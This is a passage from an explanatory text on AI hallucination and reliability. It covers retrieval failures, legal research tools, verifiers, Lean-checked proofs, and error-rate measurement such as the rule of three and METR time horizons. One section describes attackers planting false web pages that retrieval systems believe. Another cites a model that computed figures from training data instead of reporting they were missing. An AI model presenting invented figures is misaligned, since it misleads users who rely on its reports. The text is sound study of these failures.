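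Joren and colleagues tested models of that year on three sets of questions. When the text did not contain enough information to answer the question, the models gave wrong answers more often than they declined. But the leading models were right in 35 to 62 per cent of these cases, so a rule of always declining would have lost many correct answers. Models also made errors when the text was sufficient, so Joren and colleagues conclude that better retrieval alone cannot solve the problem. They also used a separate small model to decide when to answer, based on both the sufficiency of the text and the main model's confidence. This raised the proportion of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10 per cent.

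Near misses are harder for a model to recognise than irrelevant documents. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) reports that a model declined to answer 30 per cent less often when given passages that mentioned the right answer in an unrelated context, without answering the question, than when given random passages. For the parts assistant, the page for part 7713 is probably more likely to lead to a wrong answer than a page about holiday opening hours.

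### Calculators and code

Retrieval helps mainly with arbitrary facts. Kalai and colleagues note that it may not help with miscalculations, such as miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". A one-line program always counts them correctly, but the model has to run it and give it the right word.

The same distinction applies to arithmetic. If a customer asks what 250 bolts weigh and each bolt weighs 12.4 grams, a calculator gives exactly 3.1 kilograms. If the model enters the weight of a box instead of a bolt, the calculator still multiplies correctly, but the result isn't the weight of 250 bolts.

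The error sum works here too. Suppose that a model uses the calculator for 95 per cent of the questions that need it and enters the wrong calculation 2 per cent of the time. Without the calculator, it is wrong 30 per cent of the time. The total error rate is

$$0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.034,$$

or 3.4 per cent, although the calculator itself never makes a mistake. A better calculator would not reduce this figure at all.

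*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a case in which a model incorrectly added two numbers from a retrieved text and reported 50 million dollars. A calculator would prevent this error if the arithmetic was wrong, but not if the two numbers didn't belong together. In another case, the necessary figures were missing, and the model calculated an answer from financial knowledge in its training data instead of reporting that they were missing. Using a calculator there would have made the answer look more trustworthy but would not have improved its accuracy.

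Unlike doing a sum, running code produces an error message for some mistakes. If a model calls a function that doesn't exist in a software library, the program stops, and the model can try again. But a program that adds sales tax twice runs normally and returns a wrong price. Even an invented package name may not cause an error, because somebody may have registered a harmful package under that name.

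### Legal research tools in 2024

Magesh and colleagues measured how often complete retrieval systems fail. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not pick questions on which the products did badly. Between March and May 2024, they tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Legal experts scored the answers by hand. Another scorer independently assessed 48 of the answers and agreed with the original scores in 85 per cent of cases.

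An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. "Incomplete" covers refusals and correct answers without sources. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
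| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without access to documents. But direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Ask Practical Law AI had a low overall hallucination rate largely because it often failed to give a complete answer. Its database contained only articles by the company's own lawyers, not the cases and statutes themselves.

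The causes of hallucination differed between products. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 per cent of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI but only 20 per cent of those from Westlaw, where reasoning errors contributed to 61 per cent. An answer could have several causes. Better retrieval would therefore probably have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw, and better reasoning would have helped Westlaw more. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to include a false statement.

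The study refutes the claim that retrieval had eliminated hallucination. It doesn't show how often lawyers got false answers in daily work, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and say their figures are not an unbiased estimate of the rate for ordinary queries.

The figures are also old. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study does not cover two newer products, LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. In April 2026, a US appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). This single case shows that errors still occur with newer tools, but not how often.

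### Web search on and off

On short factual questions, web search now removes most errors. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answers 95.1 per cent of SimpleQA correctly. When Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5, apparently without search, it answered 49 per cent correctly. Since about 3 per cent of SimpleQA's reference answers may be wrong, the result with search is close to the highest score the test can measure.

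Fan and colleagues built a harder test with 950 opening questions about law, medical guidelines, research papers and programming. Some of the legal questions come from the study by Magesh and colleagues. The model under test has to cite a source for each factual claim, and a second language model asks it follow-up questions. For programming, the test scores whole answers. In the other three areas, a third model splits the answers into individual claims, fetches the full text of the sources, and checks whether each source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim.

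Claude Opus 4.5 failed on about 60 per cent of claims without web search and about 30 per cent with it. GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search also failed on about 30 per cent. Even with search, many claims went beyond what their sources supported. In one example, the model cited a real paper about SimpleQA for the claim that the test covers knowledge that changes over time, but the paper requires answers that stay the same.

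A true claim with the wrong source counts as a hallucination here, as it does for Magesh and colleagues, so these percentages are not shares of false statements. The checking model also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims that two people had assessed, it agreed with them 97 per cent of the time on whether the reference was right, but only 88 per cent on whether the source supported the claim. Newer models may also do better.

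Even so, the error rate here is still about 30 per cent, compared with 5 per cent on SimpleQA. The SimpleQA questions have one short answer that a search can find, while the harder questions require a model to combine specialised sources over several turns. Fan and colleagues found that errors became more common later in the conversation, as models built on their own earlier mistakes.

### Outdated, wrong and planted sources

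A system can find a document, read it correctly and cite it, and still give a false answer because the document is false. In law, this often happens because the law has changed. When asked about abortion cases, Lexis+ AI described a legal test that the US Supreme Court had abolished in 2022. It cited a case that relied on an older one the Court had overruled. The cited case had not itself been overruled, so a warning label on overruled cases would not have caught the error.

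Updating the documents doesn't always help either. Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake while citing three articles that discussed the change in the law, one of which mentioned the change in its title.

For the parts manufacturer, whether a misprint causes an error depends on the choice of ground truth function. So far, the correct output has been the diameter printed in the catalogue. If the catalogue gives 8 mm for a part that measures 9 mm, an assistant that answers "8 mm" does not hallucinate in the formal sense, but the customer's nut won't fit. Retrieval can make the assistant's answers match the catalogue, but somebody has to measure the parts to correct the catalogue itself.

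A planted document is worse because somebody wrote it to look right. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) imitates this in an experiment with 1,000 questions and small models. The researchers took a passage containing the right answer, replaced that answer with a plausible wrong one, and mixed the passage with four others that did not contain the answer. The prompt allowed the models to abstain, but as the title indicates, this did not reliably protect them.

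A model that relies only on the supplied text cannot detect that a true answer in it has been replaced with a plausible false one. The definition of sufficiency used by Joren and colleagues does not require the text to be true, so a text with the false answer still counts as sufficient. A system that declines only when its documents are insufficient will therefore answer incorrectly from such a text.

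Planted passages add a separate term to the error sum. If they affect 2 per cent of questions and the model always believes them, the system with a 4.6 per cent error rate now has one of

$$0.98 \times 0.046 + 0.02 \approx 0.065,$$

or 6.5 per cent. Declining on 80 per cent of missed documents does nothing to reduce the extra errors. Nor can a developer assume that the 2 per cent will stay constant, since an attacker can choose which questions to target and publish more false pages. The manufacturer can largely avoid this by letting its assistant search only records that its own staff maintain, but an assistant that searches the open web needs some other way to check what it finds.

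## Checking answers with verifiers and proofs

An assistant that searches the open web can pass each answer to a verifier before the customer sees it. A verifier is a person, program or model that accepts or rejects an answer. It is useful if it is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. For some questions, checking an answer this well is much easier than finding the right one.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

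Boolean satisfiability is the standard example. Take the formula

$$(x \lor y) \land (\lnot x \lor z) \land (\lnot y \lor \lnot z),$$

which requires that $x$ or $y$ is true, that $x$ is false or $z$ is true, and that $y$ or $z$ is false. To test the assignment "$x$ true, $y$ false, $z$ true", one looks at each condition once and finds that all three hold. A formula with 100 variables and 400 conditions of three variables each has about $10^{30}$ possible assignments, but testing one of them takes at most 1,200 look-ups. The test works equally well whether the assignment came from a SAT solver, a language model or a series of coin tosses.

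The advantage holds only when the model answers that some assignment works. No single example can show that no assignment works, and most computer scientists believe that for some formulas every proof of this is far too long to write down.

The difficulty of finding an assignment is also less certain than it was. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published a proof by one of its models that the exponential time hypothesis is false. Under this hypothesis, satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case, even when each condition has only three variables. The claimed algorithm is faster than exponential but slower than polynomial, so it doesn't settle whether P equals NP, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains. If the proof is right, the gap between finding an assignment and testing one is narrower than anyone had shown. According to The Tribune's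 *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*, OpenAI cautioned that practical improvements will require much more research.

### No checker works for every program

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what verifiers can do. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

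No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it returns the right diameter for all 40,000 parts in the catalogue. If one existed, a programmer could use it to find out whether an unrelated program $P$ ever stops. The programmer would write a new program that runs $P$, ignores the result, and then looks up the part's diameter. The new program is right about every part if $P$ stops, and never answers if $P$ runs forever. Applying the procedure to the new program would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

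An engineer checking the manufacturer's actual look-up program avoids this difficulty. The program only searches a list, so the engineer can run it on all 40,000 part numbers and compare the results with the catalogue. For a program with infinitely many inputs, the developers can write a proof of correctness alongside the code, as Xavier Leroy and colleagues did for CompCert, a C compiler.

Similarly, with axioms as strong as those in Imamura's example, no program can decide for every statement whether a proof exists, and a search for one may never end. But a program can always decide whether a given text is a valid formal proof, because such a proof is a finite list of steps and each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Lean, a programming language for writing formal proofs, has a public leaderboard for difficult problems, where software automatically verifies submitted solutions.

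### Outside standards and self-checks

A model can also check its own answers. Under Xu and colleagues' Corollary 1, no self-check can remove all errors on every computable function, but one may still remove all errors on a particular function.

Self-checks work best where testing an answer is easier than finding it. Asked for two factors of 8,051, a model might propose 83 and 97, which it can check by multiplying them. If it proposes 3 July as a stranger's birthday, checking the date requires the same fact that the model lacked when it answered.

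Research mathematics lies in between, because a reader can check a written argument, but only with effort and expertise. In February 2026, OpenAI released its attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. The process included exchanges between an internal model and ChatGPT for verification, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. After feedback from experts, OpenAI considered at least five attempts likely to be correct but withdrew its confidence in another, which turned out to be wrong.

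An outside standard, such as a catalogue, a measurement or an expert's judgement, supplies information that the model may not have. Xu and colleagues include programmed "guardrails" among these standards. They consider guardrails more powerful than training examples, but call their use at real-world scale an open problem.

For the parts assistant, such a guardrail is easy to write. A program compares each proposed diameter with the catalogue and replaces any that doesn't match with "I don't know". The assistant then never gives a wrong diameter, however bad the model is, though a bad model will leave many customers without an answer. (With the catalogue at hand, the program could of course supply the diameter itself.)

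### What a filter lets through

Most verifiers make mistakes, so the developer needs to know how many wrong answers get past them. Suppose a generator is right 70 per cent of the time, and a verifier accepts 95 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 700 are right, and 665 of these pass. Of the 300 wrong ones, 15 pass. So 68 per cent of answers pass, and 2.2 per cent of those are wrong.

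Let $p$ be the probability that the generator is right, $a$ the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and $b$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Among the answers that pass,

$$\frac{\text{right answers}}{\text{wrong answers}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{a}{b}.$$

The ratio of right to wrong answers is 7 to 3 before the check. The verifier multiplies it by 19, which gives about 44 right answers for each wrong one. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the ratio stays the same, however many answers the verifier rejects.

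Now suppose the verifier shares many of the generator's mistakes and accepts half of the wrong answers. Then 815 of the 1,000 answers pass, and 150 of them, or 18 per cent, are wrong. This could easily happen if the same model does both jobs, if both models learned the same false statement in training, or if both read the same planted web page. A developer who tested the verifier only on right answers would not notice the problem, because it still accepts 95 per cent of those.

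The result also depends on how hard the questions are:

| Generator right | Wrong answers the verifier accepts | Answers that pass | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 68% | 2.2% |
| 70% | 50% | 81.5% | 18% |
| 10% | 5% | 14% | 32% |
| 10% | 50% | 54.5% | 83% |

A verifier that works well on easy questions can therefore be inadequate on hard ones, even if its acceptance rates stay the same. Its overall accuracy isn't enough to predict the result either. Fan and colleagues' source-checking model agreed with people 88 per cent of the time on whether a source supported a claim, but that figure doesn't measure how many unsupported claims the model accepted.

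A developer might have the generator try again whenever the verifier rejects an answer. If every attempt is independent, three attempts produce an accepted answer for about 97 per cent of questions, and still only 2.2 per cent of accepted answers are wrong. But suppose the generator always gets the same 70 per cent of questions right and the other 30 per cent wrong. If the verifier's verdict varies from one attempt to the next, each retry gives a wrong answer another 5 per cent chance of passing. With up to ten attempts, about 40 per cent of the wrong answers pass, and they make up 15 per cent of accepted answers.

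### Learning to detect errors from examples

Without a catalogue or a similar standard, a developer could try to train a verifier on examples. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies whether this can work, using a game like the one for generation in the limit. A detector receives true statements from an unknown source, one at a time, and can check whether the model can produce any given statement. After each example, it must give a verdict on whether the model hallucinates, which here means that the model can produce at least one false statement. The detector succeeds if its verdict is eventually right and stays right.

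Their first theorem shows that a detector given only true examples can succeed for every source on a list exactly when a learner could identify each of those sources in Gold's sense. Such identification is impossible for most lists.

The list of starting points again shows why. Suppose the model can produce any whole number, including negative ones. If the source is "0 upwards", the model hallucinates, and the detector must eventually report this. The adversary can then extend the examples downwards one number at a time, as in Gold's game, waiting at each step until the detector reports hallucination again. If this continues forever, the source is all whole numbers, so the model never hallucinated and the detector was wrong infinitely many times.

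(Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a different list, the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and claim that no detector exists for it. This is a slip. The greatest common divisor of the examples eventually identifies the source, so by their own theorem a detector does exist. The theorem itself is unaffected.)

The proof that detection is as hard as identification turns any detector into a learner. The learner discards candidates that lack one of the examples, runs the detector on each remaining candidate as if it were the model's output, and picks the first one the detector accepts. Candidates that omit true statements eventually fail the first test, and those that include false statements eventually fail the second.

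Labelled errors make detection possible for every countable list. The detector outputs "doesn't hallucinate" until it sees a statement labelled "false" that the model can produce, and "hallucinates" from then on. If the model can produce a false statement, that statement's label must eventually appear. But this guarantee requires correct labels for every possible statement in the long run, and real collections of labels are finite and contain mistakes. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors are enough and whether the result holds when some labels are incorrect.

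Detection in practice is easier in one important respect than in the setting Karbasi and colleagues study. Their detector has to assess everything a model could say, and a single false statement among trillions changes the correct verdict, whereas a company can use a detector that checks one answer at a time and catches most errors. Karbasi and colleagues argue that their negative result suggests detection is even harder in practice, since their setting is simpler than reality. But they also propose studying a weaker goal, in which the detector only has to flag when the density of hallucinations exceeds a chosen limit.

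The experiments they cite support using labelled errors. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's internal activity, using sentences labelled "true" or "false", and it did significantly better than methods based on the model's output probabilities. Ryo Kamoi and colleagues found that language models were poor at detecting errors in other models' responses. Neither result tests the theorem, because labelled examples help most classifiers, even when the theorem doesn't require them.

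### When a model disagrees with itself

A detector can also use the variation in a model's answers to a repeated question, which the theorem leaves out. Karbasi and colleagues describe SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method that assumes true answers tend to recur while invented ones vary and contradict each other.

Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published in Nature in 2024, measures this variation by meaning. "8 mm" and "eight millimetres" differ as text but are the same answer. A language model therefore first sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. If $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, the entropy is

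$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

If the parts assistant answers a question ten times and gives 8 mm seven times, 9 mm twice and 10 mm once, the entropy is about 1.2 bits. Ten answers that all mean 8 mm give zero, and ten different diameters give 3.3 bits. The system declines to answer when the entropy is above a chosen threshold. Later versions estimate the entropy from the model's internal activity, so the model doesn't have to generate ten answers.

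Semantic entropy misses errors that the model repeats, as did the agreement check that Kalai and colleagues tested, because ten identical wrong answers also have an entropy of zero. If half of a model's wrong answers are repeated errors, a semantic-entropy filter accepts at least half of its wrong answers. If the model is right 70 per cent of the time, about 18 per cent of the accepted answers are then wrong, or more if the filter also rejects many right ones.

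### Machine-checked mathematics in 2026

In the filtering formula, a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer has a $b$ of zero, however rarely the generator is right. Formal proof comes close to this ideal. An author writes both the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and the software checks every step. Lean lets an author mark an unfinished step with the keyword "sorry" or add new axioms, so a proper check has to reject proofs that use either.

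Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe formal proof search as a way to use language models in mathematics despite their unreliability, and evaluate it on open problems. It works only for questions that somebody can state formally, and it can't establish facts such as a stranger's birthday, which don't follow from the axioms of mathematics.

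On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so the model probably failed on most of the problems. If the failed attempts also look like proofs, a reviewer who accepts even 5 per cent of wrong arguments will accept many of them, as in the third row of the table above.

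About 42 per cent of the manuscripts' main results have formal proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which bases the figure on OpenAI's repository. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

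Together, these are 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4 per cent. This isn't an estimate of the error rate, since some of the revisions may have been minor and experts had not had time to read most of the collection. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is most concerned about the proofs without a Lean check.

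### What the formal statement leaves out

A proof checker certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Lean therefore accepts a proof that $n - (n+1) = 0$ for every natural number $n$, which looks false to a reader who assumes ordinary subtraction. A theorem with contradictory assumptions is also easy to prove, because it applies to no cases.

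Even if the statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong because at $x = 0$ the product is −1 and the expression is 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors and returned a valid proof. Anyone who saw only that Lean accepted the result might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

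They found similar differences in a much more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. Mint reported that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop the proof, and that formalisation and verification took another 17. One lemma in the written paper controls the first $m$ derivatives of a function using $m+4$ derivatives of another. The closest result in the Lean code requires $m+5$, so it is weaker. For another estimate, the code proves a different bound by a different argument.

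Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the code accurately reflects a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A valid formal proof of the right statement is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but mathematicians who want to reuse a lemma from the paper have to check that lemma separately.

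Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating mathematical texts into formal language is in general harder than the halting problem, because the texts can be ambiguous. Like Rice's theorem, this claim concerns all possible cases, and the researchers were still able to compare one paper with its code.

Checking a formal statement takes much less work than checking its proof. According to a company blog post, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August 2026 with formal proofs, is 249 pages long. Once Lean has accepted the proofs, a reader can confirm the ten results by checking only that the formal statements match the intended theorems. That check still requires understanding both the mathematics and the definitions in the code.

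Lean has checked OpenAI's proof about satisfiability, but experts are still reviewing it. OpenAI says its model found the proof on 16 October and Lean verified it the next day. Root.cz notes that the formal version establishes a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but one still strong enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis, are examining the work with Ryan Williams of MIT. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the three asked people not to treat their participation as certification. Their verdict was still pending on 7 November, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026).

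## Measuring reliability on one task and over many steps

Few customer questions have answers that software can prove correct, so a company usually has to measure how often its assistant is wrong by asking it a sample of questions and counting the errors.

The result means little without a description of the test. For the parts manufacturer, a usable claim might be: "When customers ask for the thread diameter of a listed part, in the wording and proportions of September's enquiries, version 12 of the assistant gives a diameter that differs from the catalogue for fewer than one question in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence." This claim specifies the function, the input distribution, what counts as an error, and an upper bound on the error rate with its confidence level. Refusals don't count as errors under this definition, so the manufacturer should also state what share of questions the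 assistant answers.

### No errors in 3,000 questions

Suppose an engineer draws 3,000 questions at random from September's enquiries and the assistant gets all of them right. Its error rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is $\varepsilon$ and the trials are independent, the probability of a test without errors is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{3000}.$$

If the error rate were 0.1 per cent, the probability of this test result would be just under 5 per cent, and at higher error rates it would be smaller. The engineer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 0.1 per cent.

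If a model answers $n$ questions without an error, the bound is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It makes very low error rates hard to demonstrate, since a bound of one in a million requires three million correct answers in a row, all of which have to be graded.

A single error in 3,000 raises the bound to about 0.16 per cent. An assistant well within the target can also fail the test. With a true error rate of 0.03 per cent, it has only a 41 per cent chance of answering 3,000 questions without a mistake.

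### When the bound stops holding

The rule assumes independent trials. If the 3,000 questions are about only 100 parts, each in 30 different wordings, and the assistant's mistakes depend on the part, the engineer effectively has about 100 trials and the bound is 3 per cent. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, allows for this in its own tests, where about 230 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. It weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

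Customers may also word their questions differently from those in the test. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models as agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. Most handled tool failures and changes in data format well, but many were sensitive to rewording, such as "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription".

An updated model needs a new test. If an update makes the assistant answer one question in 200 incorrectly, its error rate is five times the old bound, and the September result can't be used to detect this. A new prompt or database can have the same effect. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time, because the conditions around a system change even when the model doesn't.

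The answer key can be wrong too. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulated customer service test, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Measured accuracy rose significantly, and the agents' confidence matched their results better. On the faulty tasks, the agents had been penalised for confident right answers. A bad key can also hide errors, such as those caused by a misprint in the catalogue.

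### Errors over many steps

A low error rate on single questions may not be enough for a task with many steps. If each of $n$ steps succeeds independently with probability $p$ and nobody corrects errors, all the steps succeed with probability $p^n$.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
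| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The error rate per step doesn't determine the chance of a perfect run, because errors at different steps may not be independent. With a 1 per cent error rate at each of 100 steps, that chance can be anywhere from zero, if every run has exactly one error, to 99 per cent, if all the errors occur in the same 1 per cent of runs. A run with an error can also still succeed if the error is corrected, as when a programmer sees an error message and fixes the code.

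### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, corrected errors at every step of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

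The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and worked as follows:

1. Each call to the model asks for a single move. The prompt contains the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the position that results.
2. The system discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, because such replies are more likely to be wrong.
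3. It collects replies until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, and then passes that answer on to the next call.

Let $p$ be the probability that a single reply is right, and $k$ the lead that an answer needs. In the worst case, all wrong replies agree with one another. If replies are independent, the vote then picks the right answer with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

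If 99 per cent of replies are right, requiring a lead of three votes gives a 34 per cent chance of getting every move right, and requiring a lead of four gives a 99 per cent chance. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step.

The system completed the puzzle without an error. If the steps are independent and similar, the rule of three puts the error rate per step, after voting, below about one in 350,000. But the run is only one trial of the whole task, and one success in one trial is compatible with a success rate as low as 5 per cent. Any greater confidence has to come from the formula and its assumptions.

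One assumption is that the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If the model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer the rest of the time, voting until one answer leads by three reduces its success rate to 23 per cent. One such step among the million would make the whole run fail 77 per cent of the time.

Errors therefore must not concentrate on particular steps. In a trial on 10,000 random steps, the model never made an error on the same step in two separate runs. But in the full run, one step needed 18 rounds of voting. Without the strict length and format rules, the first two votes were also both wrong on more steps than would be expected if errors were independent. The rules reduced the number of these steps.

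Someone also has to know how to divide the task into steps. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, and every move had one right answer that the system could compare exactly. They accept that a program could solve the puzzle, but present it as a test of whether models can follow instructions over a long period. The method should suit a long order in which each line needs the same simple check. It is much less clear how to apply it to an investigation in which each result determines what to do next, though Meyerson and colleagues report promising early experiments in which models divided up large multiplications themselves.

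### Success half the time and four times in five

Most work doesn't divide into equal steps, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. METR researchers introduced the measure in 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five. Both horizons are measured in human working time, and the model itself usually takes much less.

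To find both horizons, METR fits a curve to the model's results. If $t$ is the length of a task, $h$ the 50 per cent horizon and $\beta$ the steepness of the curve, then

$$\Pr[\text{success}] = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^\beta}.$$

For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's analysis of March 2026 gives a 50 per cent horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and implies an 80 per cent horizon of a little over an hour. Raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 per cent therefore shortens the horizon by a factor of about ten. Extending the same curve to 99 per cent would give a horizon of less than half a minute.

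METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon, and extrapolating one from its fitted curve would be unwise. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a few failures on very easy tasks can change its whole shape. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 80 per cent horizon almost doubled to over two hours, but the 50 per cent horizon fell to nine hours, even though the model's results had only improved. The gap between the two horizons is probably real, but its size depends partly on the choice of curve.

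METR (2026) estimates, in a note on the measure's limitations, that measuring a 99 per cent horizon properly would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. The rule of three gives the same number for a 1 per cent error rate. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1 per cent. If 2 per cent were broken, no model could score above 98 per cent, and every model would appear to have a 99 per cent horizon of zero. METR adds that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98 per cent or more.

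A 50 per cent success rate can also combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it always fails. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company whose work resembles the first third could find the model far more reliable than its horizon suggests. But the company would need to run its own test to find out, because METR now normally runs each task six times, and six successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39 per cent on that task.

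### METR's longest estimates

METR has repeatedly warned against reading too much into its highest figures. Its tracker describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 task set. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in that set take a person eight hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours (METR, 2026). The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on the older, smaller set was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

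The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. Some are researchers' estimates, and METR's analysis suggests that about one in five of these is wrong by a factor of more than four. The tasks that appear longest are likely to include many overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR suggests that correcting for this might lower their 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. The choice of tasks matters even more. Leaving out the few public tasks reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

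In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title includes the phrase "getting harder to measure". It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models continued to improve quickly on some tasks but were weaker on those that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

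Agents' success in OpenAI's own research work also depends heavily on the task. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that their success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. In a breakdown by type of work, agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

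In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's figures to argue that the 80 per cent success horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is a good reason not to use a horizon measured on one set of tasks to forecast the horizon on another. It doesn't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks, which are mostly self-contained and can be marked automatically. METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier work.

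### The same task again

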